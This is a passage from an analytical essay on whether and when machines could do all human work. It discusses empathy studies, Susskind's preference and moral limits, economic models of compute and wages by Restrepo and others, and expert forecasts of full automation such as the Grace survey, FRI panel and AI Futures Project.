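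Under this definition, a machine without feelings cannot do emotional labour, because it has none to manage. It might still calm a passenger, which is what the airline is paying for. A passenger who wants a smooth flight may not care how the flight attendant really feels, but a bereaved person may care a great deal about how their counsellor feels.

Machines are already good at writing sympathetic replies. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) describes an experiment in which medical professionals compared doctors' answers to patients' questions on an online forum with a chatbot's answers, without knowing which was which. They preferred the chatbot's answers in 78.6% of 585 cases and also judged its answers more empathetic. In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova,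 de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025), outside raters considered the AI's replies more compassionate than those of experts, including trained crisis responders.

In both cases, the judges were not the people who needed help. Doctors who answer strangers on a forum may also write more briefly than they would speak to their own patients, so the chatbot may have beaten a hurried version of their work.

Wenger and colleagues ran four studies with 691 participants in total. In three of them, participants imagined themselves in situations such as finding that their father had died in his sleep, and in the fourth they described situations from their own lives. Each time, they chose whether to receive a reply from a person or from an AI, and the researchers always told them the truth about the source. Participants chose the human reply 57% to 62% of the time, depending on the study, but they rated the AI's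 replies as more empathetic and said that these replies made them feel more heard.

The AI's advantage was more than 0.8 points on a seven-point scale when research assistants had written the human replies. It fell to about 0.2 points when the researchers used human replies selected for quality, some written by crisis responders. Participants rated only replies from the source they had chosen, so the comparison is weaker than if everyone had rated both replies to the same situation.

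A preference of about 60% is fairly weak, given that both options were free. An hour with a therapist costs far more than an hour with a chatbot, so some people who would choose the therapist at equal prices would presumably choose the chatbot at actual prices. On the other hand, the human option was a stranger who wrote one message. Therapists and hospice nurses may know a patient for months, notice things the patient does not mention, and sit with them in silence. The studies did not test any of this, so they are better evidence about written reassurance than about caring occupations.

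Knowing who wrote a message also affects how much comfort people get from it. In an experiment that Ovsyannikova and colleagues describe, AI replies made people feel more heard than human replies did, but this advantage disappeared when recipients believed an AI had written the replies. With accurate labels, AI and human replies did about equally well. The AI's better wording roughly offset the disappointment of hearing from a machine, so an AI that wrote still better replies might make people feel more heard than a human would, even if they knew it was an AI.

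### Preference limits and moral limits

The economist Daniel Susskind gives several reasons why people might still have paid work even if machines could do every economically useful task more productively. One is comparative advantage, which applies whether or not anyone cares who does the work. The others arise because people may value how a task is done as well as its outcome. Susskind calls it a preference limit when people simply prefer a human process, and a moral limit when they believe a human ought to do the task.

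Chess illustrates a preference limit. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and chess programs have since become much stronger than any person, but human chess has grown more popular. Spectators enjoy seeing what a person can achieve, so a machine that plays better is not a substitute. People may also value knowing that a human mind made something, as visitors to the Sistine Chapel do, or they may want empathy. Susskind distinguishes understanding someone's emotions, which machines can do well, from feeling them, which he thinks would require a machine to be in some sense conscious. A dying patient may want somebody to share the feeling, and a perfectly worded reply may not be enough.

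Susskind does not think every friendly job has this protection. Shoppers dealt with cashiers because that was how they paid, and automated checkouts have replaced many cashiers. Lawyers and doctors who say clients need a personal touch may be confusing the traditional way of delivering a service with what clients want from it.

Some people object on moral grounds to automating criminal sentencing. They think that only a human should send another human to prison, even if software would sentence more consistently, perhaps because only a human can answer for the decision. Someone who holds this view has a reason to ban AI sentencing for everyone, whereas someone who prefers human chess can let other people watch machines play.

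*Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, summarises a survey of 2,357 US adults in which Simon Friis and James Riley tried to separate objections of principle from doubts about performance. Participants rated samples from a list of 940 occupations, once for AI as it was at the time and once for AI that did the job better and more cheaply than people. The public supported automating 30% of the occupations in the first case and 58% in the second. Opposition did not change for a small group of occupations that included clergy, childcare workers and therapists.

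These answers may not predict behaviour well. Many of Abel and Johnson's participants said they would pay more for human writing, but their earlier offers showed no clear sign of it. Similarly, people told Friis and Riley that therapy should be off limits to AI, but participants in Wenger and colleagues' studies chose comfort from an AI about four times in ten. Those were different people answering different questions, and a short reply is not therapy, but the contrast suggests that the list of forbidden occupations may not be fixed. The resistance still should not be dismissed, because it extends far beyond a handful of sacred occupations. Even when Friis and Riley described AI as better and cheaper, the public did not support automation in 42% of occupations.

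Susskind expects people's preference for human work to limit automation less if machines become good enough. Few people would insist on a human doctor if an AI could save many more lives. Tastes could even reverse, with people admiring art because an AI made it. In a small sign of interest in such art, three French entrepreneurs launched the Prix Pascal for fiction co-written with AI in October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *New literary prize launched for books ‘written with AI’* (2026). The prize had no jury or announced prize money at the time, so it shows the founders' hopes more than readers' tastes. Dancey-Downs, in *Literary prizes are for writers, not machines*, argues against the prize and notes that publishers have been cutting ties with authors accused of using AI.

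Whether a moral limit on automation lasts as machines improve depends on the reason for it. Someone who opposes AI judges because they make mistakes should change their mind if AI judges come to make fewer mistakes than people, but someone who believes defendants have a right to a human judge whatever the results can still object. Susskind thinks that even this second view would become harder to defend as machines improved. If AI courts convicted half as many innocent people as human courts, people who held this view would have to justify the higher risk of wrongful conviction to innocent defendants.

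### Why some jobs might resist automation

People might keep doing a job for reasons that have little to do with anyone preferring a human. The table takes jobs often considered resistant to AI and groups them by what protects them.

| What protects the job | Examples | Is a person part of what the customer wants? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has to find out what clients want and explain it to the machines | Project managers, software designers | Sometimes, if clients insist on talking to a person |
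| Human contact that can take place online | Therapists, tutors, life coaches | For some customers |
| Human contact in person | Nannies, primary school teachers, hospice carers | Often, though robots are also a long way behind |
| Authority over other people | Judges, legislators, military commanders | Often, on moral grounds |
| A personal story or performance | Memoirists, singers, actors | Yes, for much of the work |
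| A market too small to justify a special machine | Violin makers, restorers | Only if buyers value hand-made goods |
| Varied and difficult physical work | Plumbers, firefighters | Rarely |

Only some of these jobs consist of intrinsically human tasks, where people want the work done partly because a person does it. Plumbers would lose their protection from automation if robots became cheap and dexterous. A memoirist's protection is different, because a machine has no childhood to write about, however well it writes.

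Human contact is harder to classify. An online tutor might lose most pupils to software that explains fractions better, but keep those who work harder because a person would be disappointed if they didn't. How many customers fall into each group may depend on price. If AI tutoring cost a small fraction as much, human tutoring could become a luxury that many people value but few buy, leaving few jobs for tutors.

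Many occupations also combine tasks that people want a person to do with tasks that a machine could do just as acceptably. A nurse fits a drip, records a dose and reassures a frightened patient, and the patient may care about having a person only for the reassurance. A hospital could then automate much of the nurse's work and still employ nurses. How many nurses it needed would depend partly on whether reassurance works as well from someone who visits only to give it.

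### Whether full automation should include this work

AI Impacts tells its survey respondents to ignore any intrinsic advantage of being human, so they are in effect judging whether a machine would do as well if customers could not tell it was a machine. Researchers can run that test with short stories, and Chakrabarty and colleagues did roughly that.

The test is harder to apply to physical care. A patient will notice that a robot is washing them, and part of the skill may be making this less humiliating. Some patients might find a machine less humiliating than a stranger, which would make the machine better at the task. But the rule excludes objections to a machine only because it is a machine, so respondents have to guess how much of a nurse's value would remain without the part that comes only from being human.

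In sport and worship, the rule excludes most of what people value. Motorcycles are already faster than any sprinter, but they haven't automated athletics, and a faster robot wouldn't either. Software could recite a liturgy and give wise advice, but in the Catholic Church only an ordained priest can give absolution. The surveys would presumably still count a priest's work as automated once a machine could do everything that doesn't require ordination. Live music is a less extreme case, because some of the audience would be content with a good recording and a light show.

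The best argument for excluding intrinsically human advantages is that no technical progress could remove them, for example when a customer insists on a human barber. AI researchers also have no special knowledge of future tastes in nursing or religion. If a survey asked them to forecast technology and taste together, each answer would be a single date, and nobody could work out from it what the respondents thought about either.

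One argument for counting such work is that full automation means automating all work. Workers and governments want to know whether people will still have paid jobs, and these jobs are paid too. If machines took over everything else, care, worship, sport and live performance could make up most of the remaining employment. Calling that economy fully automated would mislead almost anyone who didn't know that the definition excluded such work.

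Leaving respondents to decide how much to exclude also makes their forecasts hard to compare. A respondent who thinks of nursing as intrinsically human might ignore it and give an early date for full automation. Another who expects the same progress in AI might require a machine that can do everything a nurse does except be human, and give a much later date. What people would exclude may also change over time, because public support for automating a job often depends on how well people think machines can do it.

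It seems best to exclude intrinsically human advantages from claims about whether machines could do all human work, but to count work that depends on them in claims about whether machines actually do it all. If congregations still wanted human priests, full automation could then be feasible, but it would not have happened while those priests were still working. The exclusion should cover only the bare fact of being human, not the tact, patience or sense of humour that people bring to a job, since a machine might or might not have those.

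Customers who insist on a human would reject both Drexler's services and a single general agent, so their preferences don't favour either view. Emotional work that people would accept from a machine is a better test. A service that writes one comforting reply easily fits Drexler's description of a bounded result. It is less obvious how a collection of such services would replace a counsellor who has known someone for ten years and can tell when they are hiding something.

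## Why machines able to do every task might not do all the work

In the costly-machine economy, people do all the work because the machines that could do it cost more than human labour. Machines tend to get cheaper, so this might not last. But even cheap machines could leave some work to people if it were more valuable to use the machines for other tasks. Economists have modelled how far automation would go once machines could do everything, and they disagree about how much work people would keep and what it would pay.

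### The cost of replacing an hour of work

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, treats people and computers as two ways of doing the same task. People do some of the work, and compute (computing resources, such as time on a chip) does the rest. Each task has its own exchange rate between the two, which is the amount of compute needed to replace one unit of human labour. In symbols,

X = L + Q/α

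where X is the work done on the task, L is the human labour, Q is the compute and α is the exchange rate. If no computer can do the task, α is infinite. Restrepo defines AGI as the stage at which α is finite for every task. AGI then makes full automation feasible by definition, but firms may still not want it. The equation applies equally to one general model and to many specialised services, because α measures only how much compute the task takes.

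A firm that needs an hour of work can pay a wage w, or it can buy α units of compute at a price of p each. It will choose the person as long as

w < αp

Suppose a machine uses 50 units of compute, at $0.40 each, to do an hour of a bookkeeper's work. The machine costs $20 an hour, so a firm would hire a bookkeeper who asked for $15 an hour but not one who asked for $25. If better software cut the compute needed to 20 units, the machine would cost $8 an hour, and the firm would use it instead of either bookkeeper. If drug companies then found a new use for compute and bid its price up to $2 a unit, the machine would cost $40 an hour, and the firm would hire either bookkeeper even though the machine was as good at bookkeeping as before.

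Restrepo also treats a lack of human warmth as a matter of cost. An AI therapist might make up for not being human by knowing the patient perfectly and never getting tired, but this could take so much compute that a human therapist would be cheaper. In *Discussion*, a comment on Restrepo's paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt that any amount of compute could replace an athlete, whose work is an example of Susskind's preference limits. They suggest a looser definition of AGI, which requires machines to do only enough kinds of work for the economy to grow indefinitely. Under that definition, AGI could arrive even if some work remained impossible to automate.

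### Work that growth depends on

Restrepo assumes that the supply of compute, unlike the supply of workers, grows without limit. What happens to a job then depends on whether it is a bottleneck. The economy can't keep growing unless people or machines do ever more bottleneck work, or the price of that work rises without limit. Restrepo's examples include producing energy, delivering goods and advancing science. Other work is supplementary ("accessory" in an earlier draft), meaning the economy can keep growing with a fixed amount of it. Crafts, hospitality and academic economics might be examples.

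Machines eventually take on all the bottleneck work. If only people repaired power lines, for instance, the amount of repair would stay roughly fixed while compute expanded the rest of the economy. Repairs would become more valuable, and the repairers' wage (w) would rise until it exceeded the cost of the compute needed to do the same work (αp). Supplementary work may never be automated. If plenty of people will carve wood for $10 an hour and a machine would need $30 of compute to do the same work, people can keep carving indefinitely while the compute is used elsewhere.

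People may still repair power lines after machines start doing it, because each hour of human work saves some compute. But their wages can't stay above αp, the price of the compute needed to do the same work, and in the long run the price of compute becomes constant. Wages therefore stop growing while the economy expands with the supply of compute, so labour's share of income tends to zero. If replacing all human workers would take 100 units of compute, labour can earn at most half of all income when the economy has another 100 units, and at most 1% when it has another 9,900.

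Everyone in this economy could have a job even if workers together earned almost none of its income. How many people would have jobs that machines had not taken over is an open question. The headline of Lichtenberg (2026), *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs*, goes further than Restrepo's result, which is that some supplementary work *may* stay human. Restrepo raises the possibility that machines would never take over much of today's work, but does not estimate how much.

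How soon firms automate a task once machines can do it depends on whether compute or AI research is the constraint. If compute is plentiful and AI research limits automation, Restrepo expects firms to automate each task as soon as they can, so some workers' wages may fall suddenly. If compute is scarce, firms would wait until they have enough to spare, and wages would adjust gradually.

Thompson and colleagues think it could be a long time before automation is cheaper than human labour. The yearly improvement in microprocessor performance per dollar fell from 48% in 1994–2004 to 8% in 2008–2013, although the graphics chips used for AI kept improving for longer. They also cite an estimate that people would remain cheaper for decades at tasks that computer vision can already do, even if the cost of automation halved every year. Halving every year would cut the cost a thousandfold in a decade,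 so the estimate must mostly concern tasks for which a system costs vastly more than the labour it saves, such as tasks that take a few minutes a day in a small firm.

### Comparative advantage

People often argue that humans will always have work because of comparative advantage, the principle that everyone gains if each producer does the work for which it gives up the least, even if another producer is better at everything. The economics blogger Noah Smith gives an example in his Noahpinion post *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*. With a certain amount of compute, an AI can provide $1,000 worth of medical care or $2,000 worth of electrical engineering. A human doctor provides $200 worth of care in an hour. The AI could provide the same care with a fifth of its compute, but could instead use that compute to produce $400 worth of engineering. It is therefore better for the doctor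 to provide the care, even though the AI is five times better at it.

This is the same hiring rule as before, with engineering setting the price of compute. A person can be worth hiring under this rule, but it sets no lower limit on the wage. Smith thinks wages could keep rising, because a richer society would find ever more valuable uses for AI and have more reason not to spend compute on medicine. In Restrepo's model, society gets richer by adding compute, so the supply of compute grows along with demand. Its price then levels off and the doctor's pay stops rising, though the doctor may keep the job.

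Smith and Restrepo therefore disagree mainly about whether anything limits the supply of compute. In the introduction to a later repost on his blog, Noahpinion, Smith says the optimistic case depends on there being limits that apply to AI but not to people, such as laws restricting data centres' use of energy and land.

Without such limits, people and machines compete for the same resources. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but their numbers collapsed after motor vehicles arrived, because the land for stables and the human time spent on their care had become more valuable in other uses. The research organisation Epoch AI makes a similar argument about people in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, using a standard formula for output:

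Y = A·Lᵃ·Kᵇ·Wᶜ, with a + b + c = 1

Here A is the level of technology, L is labour (including AI workers), K is capital and W is land. If a + b is 0.8, and labour and capital both double while land stays fixed, output rises by only 74%, so wages fall by about 13%. Better technology can outweigh this, perhaps for many years, but Epoch AI expects progress to slow as technology approaches its physical limits. The article's rough guess is a one-in-three chance that wages fall below what a person needs to survive within 20 years, and a two-in-three chance within 100. People might still live well on investments or state support.

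Employing people also costs firms more than wages. *Five misunderstandings about AI's labor impacts* gives the example of chimpanzees, which nobody employs because communicating with and training them would cost too much. A firm might turn down even free human labour if waiting for a person slowed down a process that AI otherwise ran.

Restrepo is more optimistic about workers as a group. In principle, some of them could move to a zone without AI and produce what people produced before it existed, so a competitive economy has to pay workers in total at least as much as they earned then. Restrepo accepts that this argument fails if the zone has to compete with the AI economy for land or energy, though AI might also expand the supply of both. Thompson and colleagues object that the argument compares full automation with no automation, so workers could still end up worse off than they are today,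 when machines already do part of the work.

### How complex human tasks can get

The model by Korinek and Suh, in which machines master ever more complex tasks, illustrates how much workers could lose. At first automation raises wages, because the economy becomes more productive and still needs people for all the harder tasks. Later, too many people crowd into the few tasks that remain. With K units of capital and L units of labour, people lose their scarcity value once machines can do a share of tasks equal to

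K/(K + L)

In one example there is ten times as much capital as labour, so the threshold is 10/11, or about 91% of tasks. Wages climb steeply until machines can do about 80% of tasks. They then fall by about 85%, with most of the fall coming before machines can do everything. Beyond the threshold, people earn only what the same amount of capital earns, and some of them go back to tasks that machines can do. In this model, that is exactly what they would earn without automation, so Restrepo's guarantee holds, but workers end up with no wage gain.

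Adding capital raises the threshold, so wages depend on whether investment keeps pace with automation. If human tasks have a maximum complexity, wages eventually collapse no matter how much people save and invest. If there is no maximum, wages can rise forever, provided there are enough very complex tasks. If such tasks are too rare, wages eventually collapse even without full automation.

Korinek and Suh simulated full automation after 5 years and after 20. Output grew up to ten times as fast as in their business-as-usual scenario, but wages collapsed. In another simulation, AI quickly automated many tasks but left a long tail of harder ones. Wages collapsed there too, but recovered once enough capital had accumulated. If there were enough nostalgic jobs, such as judge or priest, they could form such a tail and keep wages growing even when full automation was feasible.

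### Free data and costly accuracy

Two models from 2026 reach opposite conclusions about whether automation would be complete, although both assume that extra data helps AI less and less.

Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, assume that doing a task produces data that make machines better at it. This happens even while people do the task, so workers gradually train their own replacements. A machine's productivity at a task grows in proportion to Dη, meaning the amount of data D raised to a power η between 0 and 1. With η = 0.5, for example, machines need four times as much data to become twice as productive. Automation approaches 100% of tasks if

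σ ≤ 1/η

where σ measures how easily the economy can make do with more of one task and less of another. With η = 0.5, the condition holds for any σ up to 2. When tasks are hard to swap, the economy has to keep doing the ones for which data are scarce, and this produces the data that machines need. When tasks are easy to swap, capital may pile into the tasks with the most data and leave the rest to people, whose wages can then grow without limit. But if data from every task help with every other, at least through a chain of related tasks, automation approaches 100% whatever the value of σ.

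Even then, the share of tasks left to people shrinks slowly, following a power law, so each halving takes longer than the one before. If the share were inversely proportional to time, for instance, it would fall from 20% in year 10 to 10% in year 20 and 5% in year 40. This slow decline assumes a fixed stock of capital. When Farboodi and colleagues let capital accumulate, output grows explosively but wages still stagnate.

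By contrast, Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) assume in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* that firms have to pay for accuracy. Making a good system nearly perfect can cost far more than making it good. A firm therefore stops improving the system when the next improvement would cost more than the labour it saves, and people do the remaining work. The table gives invented figures for a factory that spends $100,000 a year inspecting parts.

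| System | Yearly cost | Labour saved | Net saving for one firm | Net saving per firm if 100 firms share the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | $10,000 | $80,000 | $70,000 | $79,900 |
| Very good | $40,000 | $95,000 | $55,000 | $94,600 |
| Good enough to need no inspector | $160,000 | $100,000 | −$60,000 | $98,400 |

On its own, the factory would buy the good system and keep paying people for a fifth of the inspection work. If it could share the cost with 99 similar factories, it would do best to automate inspection completely.

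Li and colleagues applied their model to 420 computer vision tasks, using a survey of 3,778 experts to estimate how accurate a system must be. For firms acting alone, automation was worthwhile for about 11% of this work, measured by pay, and most of the saving came from partial automation. The share rose sharply when firms across the economy shared systems, which then typically did most of a task and left a small part to people. Firms usually buy language models as shared services, so the 11% figure is probably a poor guide to office work.

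Li and colleagues argue that partial automation is often the cheapest outcome in the long run, rather than just a stage on the way to full automation. But they calculate this from current technology and prices, whereas Farboodi and colleagues assume that data accumulate forever, at no cost and without going out of date. The truth is presumably somewhere in between. Recording how nurses or electricians work costs money, but once a shared model has learned from the recordings, other firms do not have to pay for them again. The cost of accuracy probably matters more over the next few years. Over several decades, it seems unlikely to stay high enough to protect the remaining work.

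### Physical work

Restrepo counts energy as part of compute where necessary and assumes that computers can control whatever machinery a task requires, so α is finite for physical tasks too. Bara (2025) questions this in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*. Moravec's paradox is the observation that things people find easy, such as walking or picking up a cup, can require far more computation than logic or mathematics.

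Suppose α were infinite for some essential physical task, such as pulling cable through an old building. A growing economy would always need people for it, and Bara shows that labour could then keep a constant share of income. But machines would be unable to do that task, so full automation would not be feasible. Machines could be able to do every task and still leave physical work to people permanently only if α were finite but huge and the supply of compute stopped growing before robots became affordable.

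Bara also gives a numerical example in which compute grows by about 22% a year. Machines take over cognitive work after about 12 years and physical work after about 92. These dates are very sensitive to the inputs, so the example can't be used to predict when robots might replace electricians. If compute doubled every year, the 92 years would shrink to 27. The units also seem to be wrong, because Bara puts the world's AI compute at about 10²² operations per second but starts the example with 10²² operations per *year*. Correcting this would mean machines take over physical work in about year six. But the example has only about half a million workers, and a workforce a thousand times larger would add about 35 years.

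### Deciding when machines do all the work

The strictest definition of full automation based on use would require that nobody works. The economy-wide models never reach that point, because they assume that wages adjust until everyone has a job. But people might refuse to work if wages fell far enough. If a machine could clean offices for $2 an hour, most cleaners with another source of income would stay at home, and a minimum wage of $15 would prevent the others from legally matching that price. Whether people stop working entirely could then depend on pensions and labour law as much as on machines.

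A definition could instead set a threshold such as 99%, but it would have to specify 99% of what.

| Model | Do machines come to do 99% of tasks? | Do machines' owners come to receive 99% of income? |
|---|---|---|
| Restrepo | Only if people keep very few supplementary tasks | Yes |
| Korinek and Suh, with a maximum complexity | They could, but people may still do some of the same tasks | Yes, once there is enough capital |
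| Korinek and Suh, with no maximum and many very complex tasks | Yes, but never 100% | Not if wages keep up with output |
| Farboodi and colleagues, if σ ≤ 1/η | Yes, but slowly, and 100% only in the limit | Yes, since wages stagnate while output grows |
| Li and colleagues, for firms acting alone | Usually not | The model does not cover this |
| Bara, with infinite α for some essential tasks | Only if there are few such tasks | No |

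If automation is measured by income, Restrepo's economy would eventually count as almost fully automated, even if most people still worked full time in hotels, workshops and courts. Counting tasks is a better way to tell whether machines do the work that people used to do.

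## How full automation is forecast and measured

Economic models can describe what happens once machines can do every task, but not when that will be. To estimate how close full automation is, researchers either ask well-informed people for forecasts or test AI systems on samples of real work.

### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

In autumn 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had recently published in six leading AI venues, the largest survey of its kind at the time. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, which the survey called high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). It gave the same chance that machines would be able to do so for every occupation, or full automation of labor (FAOL), by 2116.

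Both dates are the years when the average of respondents' forecasts reached 50%. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, then averaged the curves. Two people who put the chance of HLMI by 2047 at 90% and 10% would therefore produce the same average for that year as two people who both said 50%. Individual answers varied widely, and the average curve for HLMI reached 10% by 2027.

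The 50% date for HLMI barely changed between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, from 2061 to 2060. Between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 launched, it moved 13 years earlier, and the date for FAOL moved 48 years earlier. It was reasonable to respond to the news, but forecasts that move so far in a year are probably based on little else.

### Why the two dates were 69 years apart

HLMI and FAOL seem to be nearly the same event, so the gap between the two dates is hard to explain as a forecast about technology. The gap was also more than sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, so it is not a fluke. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the HLMI question and 774 answered the FAOL question. Grace and colleagues assigned the questions at random, so the two groups probably had similar views about AI and gave different dates because they read different questions.

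Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so someone who feared a war or a ban on AI research might have given a later date for FAOL. Suppose a respondent saw a 40% chance that disruption would prevent full automation for good. Their overall chance of FAOL would reach 50% only when the chance without disruption reached 83%, which could take decades longer. For a respondent who saw a 5% chance of such disruption, the required figure would be only 53%. The difference in wording therefore explains most of the gap between the HLMI and FAOL dates only if many respondents saw a large chance of such disruption.

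Before giving a date for full automation, the FAOL group also had to estimate when machines would be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation they expected to be among the last automated. Full automation can't come before the last job is automated, so people who had just thought of a job that is very hard to automate may have given a later date. The HLMI group may have pictured more ordinary tasks, even though their question said "every task".

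Grace and colleagues also suggest that people may have thought of physical work when they read about occupations but not when they read about tasks. The jobs that respondents named as likely to be among the last to be automated don't fit this explanation well. If respondents expected slow progress in robotics to delay FAOL, they should have named more physical jobs, such as roofing and plumbing. The most common category was computer and mathematical work (91 answers), followed by science (77), healthcare practitioners (56), management (49), and arts, entertainment and media (39).

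Some of the FAOL group may also have forecast when machines would actually replace workers, although the question told them to think about feasibility. That would add decades if they expected firms, unions and governments to move slowly. Finally, some respondents may well have believed that doing an occupation takes more than doing its tasks, but 69 years seems a very long time for machines that can do every task to learn to combine them.

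Grace and colleagues do not know which explanation is right. The list of hard jobs seems most likely to matter, and a future survey could test this by asking some respondents, before the HLMI question, to name an occupation they expect to be among the last automated.

The survey did test another difference in wording. Half of the respondents were given three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and asked in which year HLMI would reach each one. The other half were given periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and asked how likely HLMI was within each. Those who gave years put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, or about 2040, while those who gave probabilities put it 34 years away, or about 2057. Mentioning 50 years may have made such a long wait seem more reasonable. The headline date gives the two versions equal weight because nobody knows which is more accurate.

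### A forecast that came true early

The survey also included 39 narrower tasks. Of these, respondents gave the latest date to solving long-standing open problems in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. They put a 50% chance on this happening by 2050, 27 years after the survey. One of these problems, the Riemann hypothesis, was proved with the help of AI in November 2026, only about three years after the survey.

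It may not be the only one. In the same month, Linford (2026) reported in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* on a computer-checked proof that OpenAI's AI had produced in Yang–Mills theory, the subject of another Millennium Prize problem. The written version was 1,147 pages long, and OpenAI had not released it.

A 50% date of 2050 leaves some chance of success much sooner, so an early proof does not strictly refute the forecast. It would also be unfair to judge 39 forecasts by the most striking miss. But the miss does suggest that respondents had the order wrong. They expected that in 17 years robots would be able to wire a new house, before AI could prove theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals (22 years) or solve a famous open problem. Moravec's paradox would suggest the opposite order, which has so far been closer to what has happened.

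The same mistake may affect the forecasts for full automation. Many in the FAOL group thought computer and mathematical jobs would be among the last to be automated. If they chose late dates because of those jobs, the dates may be too late. Respondents who were relying on quick progress with robots could have chosen dates that are too early.

### Two forecasts from 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, along with superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in April and May 2026 the institute asked them about a commercially available AI system that could outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system would have to do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, at no more than five times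 the cost of human labour. It is compared with how well people worked in 2025, so workers who improve by using newer AI do not raise the standard.

The median expert gave 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. Both dates assume that by 2100 a majority of the panel will agree that such a system exists, to which the median member of each group gave an 80% chance. The dates are therefore earlier than the ones at which people thought the system more likely than not. For the experts, an 80% chance that it ever happens this century and a 50% chance of 2050 or earlier if it does come to

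0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

or about 40% by 2050. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%. The experts' conditional chance was 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065, so that would be in the late 2050s. This is only approximate, because the median answers to two questions need not come from the same person.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, expects much faster progress. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. The term means roughly an AI that a company would choose, with no human researchers, over the world's best human researchers with no AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They describe this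 AI as able to automate all white-collar work, so electricians and nurses might still be working.

In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had moved the group's forecasts only slightly earlier. The group changed them in November mainly because of a report by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, on how fast Anthropic was making progress. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

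METR guessed that AI itself might account for 80% of the acceleration. The increase from 1 to 1.9 is 0.9, and 80% of that is about 0.7, which fits METR's estimate that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, under even its most aggressive model, the chance of such a large effect by November had been less than 4%.

Lifland and colleagues then estimated a date in several ways. Extending the recent trend in AI's "research taste", roughly its ability to choose good research ideas, gave July or September 2027. Extending people's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work gave mid-2028. Among the runs of their main model that matched the METR estimate, the median was February 2027, but it moved later when they also required a smaller speed-up in May.

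These dates agree fairly well, but several depend on the same METR report or on other figures about Anthropic. METR did not run a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Faster progress on clearly defined tasks might also help less with research with unclear goals, or with most white-collar work outside AI companies.

### How much of the disagreement is about wording

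The forecasts cover different work and make different assumptions.

| Forecast | What machines must be able to do | What the forecast assumes | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 2023 | Every task, better and more cheaply than workers | Science continues without major disruption | 2047 |
| FAOL, 2023 | Every occupation, better and more cheaply than workers | Nothing comparable | 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, 2026 | 90% of non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, better than 90% of professionals | Most of the panel will agree by 2100 that such AI exists | 2050 |
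| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Virtually all white-collar tasks, better than top experts | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Around the end of 2027 |

Wording and question order probably explain most of the gap between HLMI and FAOL, because the respondents came from the same population in the same year. They explain much less of the gap between the two 2026 forecasts. The AI Futures Project chose a harder milestone than the Forecasting Research Institute, since it requires AI to beat the top experts and do virtually all of the work. If the two groups agreed about technology and differed only in their definitions, the AI Futures Project's date should be later.

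Some of the conditions, however, could make the institute's dates later. The institute asked about a commercial product with a limit on its running cost, and about whether a majority of the panel would agree that it existed. If a company built such an AI in 2028 but kept it for internal use until 2031, the two groups could give dates three years apart for the same system. The institute's experts could also allow for a deliberate slowdown, which could delay the product further. It is hard to explain a difference of more than twenty years this way, so most of it is probably a real disagreement about AI.

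The forecasters also had different evidence, because the institute finished its survey six months before METR published its report. Some panel members might since have moved their dates earlier. The panel's forecast for one short-term measure had already proved a little slow. METR's time horizon is the length of software task that a model can complete at a given success rate, with length measured by how long a human expert would take. At 80% success, the longest horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20th, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed in May.

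Forecasts also depend on who answers the question. The experts in 2026 gave a slightly later date (2050) than the AI researchers in 2023 (2047), even though they could ignore physical work, had a looser cost limit and had seen three more years of progress. The institute's experts include economists and policy researchers as well as AI scientists, and its question was more elaborate. The two dates refer to different machines, so their closeness doesn't show that a consensus held through three years of new evidence.

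### Freelance projects

Direct measurements of automation don't rely on people's predictions. The Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs developed the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI on projects that clients once paid freelancers to do, including architecture, animation, audio, data analysis and web apps. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects where the AI's version is at least as good. The rate was at most 2.5% when the index came out. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports later rates of 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.1 and 5.2, so the best current model may well do better.

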